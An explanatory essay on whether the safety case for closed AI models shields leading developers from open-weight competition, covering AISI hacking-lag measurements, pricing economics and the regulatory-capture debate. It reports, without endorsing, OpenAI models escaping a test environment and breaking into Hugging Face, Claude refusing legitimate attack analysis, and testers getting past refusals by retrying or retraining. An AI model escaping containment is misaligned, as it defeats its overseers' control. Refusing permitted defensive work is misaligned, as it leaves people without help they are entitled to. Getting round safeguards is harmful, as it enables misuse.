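# Do safety arguments for keeping AI models closed protect the leading AI companies from competition?

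## What is the time-window argument, and what is it accused of?

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. If the developer keeps the weights private, the model is closed, and customers can use it only through the developer's service. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models are closed. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have mostly come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and they trail the best closed models by some months.

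Many people who worry about AI misuse think those months are valuable because society can prepare for a capability while only a few companies control it. Critics reply that the months mainly benefit the companies that sell closed models.

### Why nobody can recall an open model

According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, repair safeguards as people find holes in them, ban a user or withdraw the model. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but anyone who has the weights can often train the refusals away. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without retraining the model, by trying a few more times.

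Users like open weights partly because a release is permanent. No provider can later change the model or discontinue it, and a company can run it privately without sending data back to the provider. The same permanence means that a developer can reverse a decision to wait, but not a decision to publish.

### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the time-window argument runs like this:

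1. Dangerous capabilities appear first in closed models.
2. Open-weight models match those capabilities after a lag.
3. Defenders can use the lag to prepare.
4. Delay therefore has safety value, and the lag is worth preserving or lengthening.

The evidence for premise 1 is good, at least for hacking. AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, and closed models have consistently performed best. In April 2026 two of them, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that by December two newer OpenAI models were taking over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, though with their safeguards switched off and no human defenders.

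Premise 3 needs more support. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restricted access to a quarantine. Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing so that firms with widely used software could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. There is some evidence that this happened. A social-media summary of a new paper, which appears in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026), says 13 large US firms with access disclosed about 120% more flaws, measured against 267 Chinese technology firms without it. The increase was about 40% when measured against 26 large non-Chinese firms, which is probably the fairer comparison. The evidence is also limited because Anthropic chose the 13 firms and the paper counts only disclosed flaws.

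Finding a flaw is also far from enough to protect a hospital. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that hospitals, utilities and port authorities lack the staff to turn model access into working defences. As a warning, they cite China, which contained Covid-19 for two years but had weaker vaccines and low uptake among the elderly, and then suffered a wave of deaths when the restrictions ended. Fixes can also help attackers. An October 2026 report listed in *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's index of its work on the subject, describes how its researchers used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users.

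Even if all three premises hold, the argument shows that delay has some value, but not that this value outweighs the drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon, who favour managed access, list several drawbacks: useful products reach people later, outsiders cannot check a developer's claims about its own model, and there is a sharp divide between those who have the technology and those who do not.

### Toner's case for short delays

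Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, named this window the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, and other writers have taken up the term. The buffer is the period between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, or have seen it shown, and when it becomes widely available.

Her reasoning starts from two opposing cost trends. Training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, reaching it again gets cheaper every year. A level that required a world-class computing cluster often requires only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Policy can therefore target either the frontier or a fixed capability. A frontier target covers whichever systems are the most advanced at the time, and because those need enormous clusters, a government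 can hope to keep track of the few organisations that build them. A fixed-capability target covers a set level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage, and the number of people who can reach that level grows without limit.

Toner thinks that indefinite restriction would fail to prevent misuse by terrorists and criminals, because such misuse is a fixed-capability problem. She is criticizing a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models out of malicious hands through chip tracking, secured weights and safeguards. She asks the reader to imagine that the uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking, until inspectors had to investigate anyone with a large enough plot of land. Inspections would become both more invasive and less effective.

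She does favour short delays, and values the existing lag of months or years between private frontier models and their open equivalents. She also wants better forecasting of dangerous capabilities, which would lengthen the buffer by letting preparation start earlier. Forecasting restricts nobody, so criticisms of delay do not apply to that part of her proposal.

Toner grants that very fast progress could make the buffer too short to matter, and she does not extend the argument to the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. She also remarks that many people who publicly argue for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want open releases delayed by a year or two. If so, part of the dispute over open models arises because advocates publicly defend a permanent restriction when they want a temporary one.

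### How long is the window?

AISI's July 2026 analysis is the most careful public attempt to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. AISI takes an open-weight model, finds the older closed model that performs about as well, and counts the months between their release dates.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from technically literate novice (18 tasks) to expert with ten or more years in the field (8 tasks). Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which both came out four months earlier, in February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

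AISI built cyber ranges for the second kind of test. These are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not a leader in hacking even then. Overall, AISI puts open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured internally from January to September 2025.

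AISI acknowledges limits to this finding. It used fewer ranges than tasks and treats the range result as weaker evidence. The ranges had no active defenders, and testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The result covers only hacking. AISI also declines to predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, which is what alarmed people. Defenders therefore can't use a four-month lag behind February's models to predict when an open model will match Mythos Preview.

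Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading model in general ability by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model on an index that combines many benchmarks and found the latest date when the leading model was not significantly better. This is a generous standard, and the lag grows to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher. Epoch AI thinks its figure may understate the gap, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The gap therefore widened slightly on Epoch AI's general index but narrowed on AISI's hacking tests, so it is too early to describe a single trend.

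Other estimates of the lag in hacking are similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research put it at 5.7 months, in a study of 291 tasks whose newest models were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Alexander Barry applied Epoch AI's method to GLM-5.3 in October 2026 and estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI has not yet estimated a lag in months for Moonshot's Kimi K3, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with AISI's American counterpart, reports that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models.

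The gap between restricted and open models seems to be widest on long operations. In November the evaluation company Vals ran two simulated break-ins. Mediafax reports that a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder break-in, which required moving from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

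All the estimates in months share the weakness of counting from public release. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* notes that American companies tend to take months to release a model, while Chinese companies use the same months to keep improving theirs. The lag is longer when counted from the day a capability first existed, but only the developer and its chosen partners can use the extra time.

### Which policies does the argument support?

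People invoke the time window for at least five different policies, and it does not support them equally.

- Voluntary withholding means that a developer holds back a model or its weights by its own choice. Glasswing is an example, but closed developers are not alone in this. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports, and Abdullahi, in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, describes the company delaying the weights while it completed safety work.
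- Pre-release tests tell governments what is coming, which is the forecasting half of Toner's proposal. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk, but according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, it covers certain closed models and reportedly no open ones so far. In that form the burden falls on the market leaders.
- Limits on distillation would stop developers from training one model on the outputs of another, a cheap way to catch up. They would lengthen the lag for every capability, harmless ones included. Ee and Kraprayoon call the adversarial kind "profoundly difficult to stop".
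- Chip controls suit frontier targets. Toner considers them useless against someone with eight processors in a basement, and much more realistic as a way to reduce the number of players who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands.
- A ban would make it illegal to publish weights, perhaps above some level of capability. The time-window argument can justify a temporary ban at most, because it assumes that the capability will spread in the end. Anyone who wants a permanent one needs a further argument, for instance that no amount of preparation would be enough.

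### The charge, in three versions

The accusation is that closed developers exaggerate the danger of open models to win rules that protect their moat, a lasting advantage that stops competitors from taking their customers. This would be regulatory capture, which happens when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public.

That sentence contains three claims. The first, about motive, is that the advocates are insincere and would drop the argument if it stopped being profitable. The second, about effect, is that the policy benefits incumbents, the companies already leading the market, whatever anybody intended. The third, about merit, is that the argument is unsound, because a premise is false or because delay does more harm than good. Private messages and expensive choices are evidence about motive, prices and compliance costs are evidence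 about effect, and measured lags, attacks and repairs are evidence about merit.

Any of the three can be true without the others. Suppose a closed developer's executives care only about weakening Z.ai, and they persuade Congress to restrict American companies from publishing weights. Chinese developers keep publishing theirs, and customers keep downloading them. The executives were insincere and gained almost nothing, but none of this shows whether six months' notice helps a water utility.

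The effect can also occur when no advocate of delay has a bad motive. Toner argues against the permanent restrictions that would suit an incumbent best. But the delay she favours still benefits closed developers, because they face no free equivalent of their newest product while it lasts.

On the merits of the time-window argument, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, revisits an earlier claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He had said the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had got out in April. He thinks GLM-5.3 has since reached the same level, and he had seen little public evidence of great harm before a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people named "Black October". He largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. If he is right, the time-window argument overstates the benefit of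 delay, even if all its supporters are honest and no company gains customers.

People arguing about open models often switch between these claims. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes the wider gap on AISI's cyber ranges as a sign that open models generalise less well than proprietary ones. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so this reading favours his own product. A better reason to doubt it is that, according to AISI's own analysis, the range results alone cannot show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

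## How could keeping models closed protect a developer's profits?

Anyone who claims that safety arguments protect closed developers from competition has to explain how later or fewer open-weight models would leave those developers with more money. The possible explanations involve the price a developer can charge, the costs its rivals bear, the legal fears of corporate buyers, and the choice of tests that every model must pass.

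### Higher prices while a capability is exclusive

When only closed models can do a job, customers have to pay a closed developer's price. Once an open-weight model can do it too, any hosting company can download the weights and sell access, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. The closed developer then has to cut its own price, offer something the open model lacks, or lose the customer.

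AISI published prices alongside its July 2026 hacking tests. Developers bill by the token, a fragment of text that a model processes. A cyber-range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, V4-Pro got less far into the network, so its price is not for the same amount of work.

A fairer comparison uses only the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, which are probably the easier ones. On those tasks, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI calculated costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so real bills may differ.

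Prices for a given level of performance fall fast. TechCentral.ie, in *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, cites an estimate by the investment research firm Morningstar that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance dropped from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026. Open models aren't the only cause, since closed developers undercut each other too. Because prices fall so fast, a closed developer has to make most of its money early in a model's life. Anthropic earned more than 80% of one recent quarter's revenue from models less than six months old, and open-weight models take about six months to catch up. This doesn't prove that exclusivity earned the money, since some of those customers would have moved to the newest Claude regardless.

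### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can also profit by making its competitors' business more expensive. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out this theory in a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*. They contrasted the strategy with predatory pricing, where a firm sells at a loss to drive out a rival and hopes to recover the money later. Raising a rival's costs doesn't require selling at a loss, and the strategy works even if the rival stays in business, because a rival with higher costs sells less or charges more. It is profitable even when it raises the firm's own costs, provided that the price the firm can charge rises by more than its average cost.

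Compliance duties can have this effect when they cost about the same for every developer. Suppose a law requires tests, an outside audit and security staff, which together cost $10 million a year. Anthropic took in about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus by the blogger thezvi. Compliance would cost Anthropic about 0.03% of that revenue, compared with 10% for a developer with sales of $100 million.

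A duty with a fixed cost doesn't affect the cost of running an open model that is already out, but it can affect a developer's decision to publish one. In *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm whose startups buy AI models, points out that an American developer that publishes its weights gives up most of the income from them, because whoever hosts the model keeps the hosting margin. That leaves little revenue to cover the $10 million, so even a modest duty could stop the release. An open developer can't meet some other duties at any price. A law that required developers to monitor users or withdraw models, for example, would amount to a ban on publishing weights.

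How much a safety rule benefits incumbents depends on whom it covers. A duty on American developers raises costs for American open-weight projects but not for those of Moonshot, a Chinese developer. To reduce competition from Chinese weights, the rule would have to cover the American companies that host or use them. Foundation Capital thinks the US government could control what those companies distribute and buy.

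### Legal uncertainty

The threat of a ban can be enough to help closed developers. Suppose a bank would save $1 million a year by using a Chinese open-weight model, but would have to spend $5 million to replace it quickly if the government banned it. If the bank puts the chance of a ban that year above 20%, the expected cost exceeds the saving, and it buys a closed model. Developers of open models face a similar calculation. Foundation Capital argues that as long as policymakers openly consider bans, every American open-model project risks losing its market before the model ships.

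The usage figures Foundation Capital gives show little fear among buyers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models handled over 60% of the tokens from US firms in July 2026, up from under 10% at the start of 2025. That same month, the press reported a renewed push to ban Chinese models. But OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models, so they have less to lose from a ban than a bank does.

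Closed models also carry legal risk. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter's account of Anthropic's prospectus, reports that Anthropic disclosed suspending all customer access to two models after the US Commerce Department restricted their export in June, and that it said similar restrictions could return. A cautious buyer might conclude that keeping weights on its own servers is safer.

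### Influence over tests and standards

If governments require safety tests, someone has to choose the tasks, the pass mark and what counts as an adequate safeguard. Closed developers have the most experience with the most capable models, so officials have good reason to ask their advice. Any self-serving influence would be hard to detect, because expert advice can also benefit the developers who give it.

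AISI's results show that the choice of test can determine which models a rule covers. If a government required a licence for any model as capable as Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 would need one based on AISI's short hacking tasks, where the two were level, but not based on the ranges, where GLM-5.2 did worse. The method also matters when testing safeguards. Examiners who are allowed to retrain a model can remove the refusals from many open-weight models, whereas examiners who work through a developer's own service also face its monitoring and can be banned. There is a reasonable safety case for testing each product in the form that attackers would get it, but this would still favour closed developers.

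### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed a prospectus for a public share sale on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, an operating loss of $567 million, and purchase and lease commitments of about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026) says Anthropic expects about half of the commitments to come due before the end of 2030. About $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. That is more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, which would be about $68 billion.

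Anthropic is sensitive to price. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that the company's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. It still has plenty of money. thezvi counts $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and considers the company profitable because most of its reported net loss comes from accounting changes in the value of convertible notes.

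A prospectus also has to list risks to the business. Companies write these sections partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning there is weak evidence of what managers really expect. Several of Anthropic's warnings bear on competition from open-weight models:

- Anthropic warns that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", in a passage that TechCentral.ie quotes. The words cover competition from closed models too.
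- On distillation, CTB with Zhou Zhou report that Anthropic lists commercial and safety harms together. Copying could erode what sets its models apart, let competitors launch cheaper products, and reproduce capabilities without its safety controls.
- On regulation, the same account has Anthropic warning that stricter rules in the US and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster.
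- Anthropic tells investors that its own safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, again according to TechCentral.ie.

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* includes a warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic's business.

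The warnings about regulation are consistent with an incumbent that gains from rules that also apply to its foreign competitors, or that stop them from copying its models, but not with one that welcomes any rule. The distillation warning links the two kinds of interest most clearly, because restricting distillation would serve both.

### What one more month is worth

A simple formula gives a sense of scale:

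Revenue protected = monthly revenue × share of revenue from customers who would otherwise switch

Anthropic takes in $17 billion a quarter, or about $5.67 billion a month. If a tenth of that came from customers who would leave as soon as an open model matched Claude, one more month without such a model would protect about $0.57 billion in revenue. That equals the company's operating loss for the whole third quarter, but it is under 1% of the commitments due in the next twelve months.

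The 10% is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. The formula also leaves out customers who stay but get a lower price. The last column of the table includes them, assuming that Anthropic has to cut prices by 20% to keep them and that they use no more than before. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, according to TechCentral.ie.

| Share that would switch | Protected in one month | Protected, if those who stay would get a 20% price cut |
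|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.06 billion | $1.18 billion |
| 5% | $0.28 billion | $1.36 billion |
| 10% | $0.57 billion | $1.59 billion |
| 20% | $1.13 billion | $2.04 billion |
| 40% | $2.27 billion | $2.95 billion |

When few customers would leave, nearly all the value of exclusivity comes from the price paid by those who stay. A developer could therefore gain a lot from delay even if it expected to lose very few customers. These amounts are all revenue, not profit. They also cover only a single month, whereas a permanently longer lag would bring a similar gain with each new generation of models.

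The evidence on how many customers would switch is mixed. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* says that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and that many large clients have no long-term contract. If those two are about the same size and still provide the same share of revenue, the loss of either would exceed the 10% in the example. But Financial Express reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, so any who left for open models made little difference to the total.

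Vercel routes developers' requests to different models. TechCentral.ie reports that open models processed more than half of its text in August, up from 13% in April, but that Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers had moved much of their work to open models, but mostly not the work they paid the most for.

### Reasons to doubt the protection

Delay protects only the profits that open models would otherwise take, and Anthropic has other defences. One is the computing power that large models need. Foundation Capital describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as big and expensive to run, so a company that downloads it for free still needs costly hardware or a host that has it. Another defence is distribution. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 revenue through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's report *Anthropic подаде документи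 за излизане на борсата*, which cites Reuters. But Anthropic warns investors that the big cloud providers have competing models and could favour them, which makes this defence less secure.

Product quality may matter more than either. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from June, attributes the company's lasting advantage over competitors to Claude Code, its programming tool, which customers have built into their software pipelines and compliance systems. PitchBook estimates that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, while the cost of switching does not fade that way. It thinks open-weight models do not replace this integration or the support that comes with it. The note predates Kimi K3, but newer figures in Financial Express are consistent with this view. Among customers who spend at least $100,000 a year, the share using both Anthropic's developer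 platform and one of its own applications rose from around 30% to over 50% in nine months.

Closed developers also compete with each other. TechCentral.ie notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held the lead for long, and that OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model to a fifth of its previous level in July. If OpenAI matches a new Claude model within weeks, Anthropic loses most of its pricing power no matter when open models arrive. In that case, a delay in open models protects the closed developers as a group, but each gets only part of the benefit.

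Safety rules also apply to the companies that ask for them. The best closed models reach any capability threshold first, so a rule based on capability would impose costs on Anthropic and OpenAI months before it affected Moonshot. Under Salop and Scheffman's test, such a rule helps the leaders only if it later raises their prices by more than it raised their costs.

Finally, open models may enlarge the market. Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst quoted by TechCentral.ie, says that customers would spend at least as much on AI in total if prices fell by 90%, provided that usage keeps growing at its current rate. Usage would have to grow tenfold to offset that cut. Foundation Capital cites an estimate that the number of tokens processed grew about 17,000-fold in four years as prices fell, so tenfold growth is plausible. But total spending includes what customers pay to companies that host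 open models. Foundation Capital expects the leading developers to keep the hardest jobs, at premium prices, and lose the high-volume work. Anthropic could then sell more every year and still earn less than if the open models had come later.

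## What do open-source advocates object to?

Many defenders of open-weight models come from the open-source tradition, in which programmers have shared code for decades, and they still call themselves open-source advocates. The term is slightly inaccurate, because a fully open-source model comes with its training data and code, and most open-weight models don't. These defenders developed their case against safety restrictions in 2023, within months of a warning that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave to the US Congress.

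### The warning and the replies, 2023

On 25 July 2023 Amodei told a U.S. Senate hearing that open-source AI was going down "a very dangerous path". Critics still quote those words, but his full claim, recorded in the transcript *Senate Hearing 118-108*, was narrower. He said that small and medium open models were not seriously dangerous, and that even the largest ones released by then carried fairly limited risks. He was worried about the models of two or three years later, above all that they might help someone make a biological weapon. He also stressed that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public.

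The two academics who testified beside him, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, agreed. Russell compared an open release to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, and said that printing advice on the packet would not free the seller from liability. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, suggested that business decisions may have driven Meta, on the other side of the debate, to release its LLaMA models.

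Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued the opposite before another Senate committee that September. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he argued that a wide community of testers finds and fixes weaknesses faster than a few companies working in private, though he conceded that not every model should be open. In an October post that DailyAI reproduces, he accused Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture. He accused Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton only of giving ammunition to people who wanted a ban, which left open the possibility that the two academics were sincere.

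Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, made the same charge that week. He said that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source (TechNewsWorld, *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*). But he supported "thoughtful regulation" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

The best early evidence for the charge came from OpenAI. Fortune (2023) quotes Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, who thought it a bad idea to open-source an extremely powerful AI but added that "the safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". By his account, then, OpenAI kept its work private in 2023 mostly for commercial reasons, though he believed the danger was real and expected it to become obvious within a few years.

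More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, also in 2023. They argued that hasty regulation could concentrate power and that public scrutiny makes technology safer, without accusing anyone of bad faith. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control is the only way to prevent large-scale harm. Amodei had not claimed this, at least in July, when he wanted smaller models to stay open.

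### The fight over California's SB 1047, 2024

In 2024 the two sides argued over SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. For models that cost over $100 million to train, it would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut the model down. The state Senate passed it 32–1 in May (Fortune, 2024), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

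The shutdown requirement alarmed defenders of open models most. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024) that this "kill switch" would devastate open-source work, because nobody wants to build on a program that someone else might delete. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group, pointed out in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that a developer cannot control copies that other people have downloaded.

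Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the latest version of the bill, the shutdown duty ended once a model left its developer's control. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the scope of this duty among several provisions that opponents had misdescribed. If Marcus read the bill correctly, Li's objection fails. But the duty would then have done nothing about the misuse of downloaded copies, which worried Amodei in 2023.

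The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected to the bill's effect on competition in a letter to Wiener. It argued that big software companies have "armies of lawyers", whereas a startup has to pay outside counsel. It also complained that the $100 million threshold did not protect people who modified a large model, however little they spent. This is a reasonable account of how compliance costs can favour incumbents, but it doesn't show that incumbents wanted the bill. The law professor Lawrence Lessig, in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024), described powerful technology interests trying to kill the bill.

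### Sacks against Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay in which he called himself "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded on X by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

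Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry, and compared such rules to the labels on food and medicine. He also argued that some openness now would help avoid the kind of reactive, restrictive regulation the nuclear industry got.

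The dispute was mainly about SB 53, a California law supported by Anthropic that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. Amodei (2025) answered in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Anthropic's own revenue was then running at $7 billion a year.

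SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold is a good answer to the complaint about startups. It is a weaker answer for open models in general, because Meta earns far more than that from advertising and would have to comply even if its free models brought in very little. But an open developer can publish a safety protocol as easily as a closed one, so SB 53 is a poor example of regulatory capture. Sacks's evidence about motive was also thin, because Clark would have written much the same essay whether he was afraid or pretending to be.

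*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes another argument between Sacks and Amodei in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. The investor Gavin Baker had said on a podcast that, according to people he trusted, Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei replied in a long post on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks then wrote that a regulatory agency for AI would leave new models waiting for approval, while China accepted no such limits.

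### Motive and effect in the 2026 arguments

The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* accuses Anthropic of wanting to "pull up the ladder behind itself". Its main evidence is Anthropic's campaign against distillation, which could turn a temporary lead in coding into a lasting one. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, doesn't allege bad faith, but he notes that the loudest safety arguments arrived when models had become cheap enough for the real competition to move to the software around them. The timing is not very suspicious, though, because he dates the dispute to Amodei's testimony of July 2023 and says that the performance gap narrowed sharply later, over the past year.

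The critics have a stronger case about the effects of restricting open models. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) that banning open weights would give a few American firms a "legally protected moat". Michael Frank, a fellow at the Wilson Center, warns in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that a licensing regime would in practice close every model.

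Amodei says he isn't asking for a ban. Quartz (2026) reports that he wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with less capable models from startups and universities exempt. Kahn thinks critics exaggerate the effect of such rules on competition. Big restaurant chains cope with food safety rules more easily than small ones, but San Francisco still has over 3,000 restaurants.

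The analogy works for rules that every business can follow. But a test that counted only safeguards users can't remove would effectively ban open-weights models above some level of capability. Whether the critics are right about the effect of the rules therefore depends on what a model must do to pass, which Amodei's general promise to "leave room for open-weights models" does not specify.

### Closed models can fail everyone at once

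Customers of a closed model depend on one company's servers, rules and legal position, so one bad decision can affect all of them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives an example. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with Claude, which refused much of the work because its guardrails didn't distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. They made progress only after switching to a version of the open-weight GLM-5.2. Governments also worry about dependence. After the US briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, Kahn reports, Britain began to assess the effects of losing the best American models.

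A closed developer can loosen its guardrails for defenders it has checked, but the checks may take too long during an intrusion. A better reply is that Hugging Face found GLM-5.2 useful even though it was several months behind the best closed models at hacking. Defenders evidently need a capable open model on hand, but that doesn't mean each new capability has to be open on the day it appears. The example is therefore a strong argument against a permanent ban, but a much weaker one against a short delay.

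### Outsiders cannot check the claims

The time-window argument depends on someone establishing what the newest models can do. For a closed model, the people who know most work for the company that sells it. Brookings points out that nobody else can examine its inner workings, whereas anyone can examine published weights. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz complained to the Senate that people predict the end of humanity with "minimal or no data" (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023).

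In late 2025, Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder, LeCun responded by accusing companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into supporting rules that would shut out open models.

Outsiders can check a claim about a closed model without its weights being released to everyone. AISI has tested closed models for years, and its results support the claim that these models lead at hacking. But official testers need the developer's cooperation, while a university researcher can study downloaded weights without it. Even open weights leave some questions unanswered, because developers usually keep the training data secret. The objection is a good reason to demand outside testing of closed models, and a developer that asks for delay while refusing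 such tests deserves little trust.

### Restrictions at home do not stop releases abroad

Frank argues that foreign open models will remain available whatever Congress does to American developers. Krikorian adds that a developer can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people Amodei feared were never customers. That last claim goes too far, because the attackers in Anthropic's 2025 report were using Claude. Anthropic could therefore ban them, though only after Claude had helped them.

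US law is also badly suited to stopping Americans from downloading foreign models. Stout notes that putting a foreign company on the Entity List restricts exports to that company but does not prevent an American from downloading its model. Freely published software mostly falls outside export rules. A ban under emergency economic powers would be open to challenge under an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

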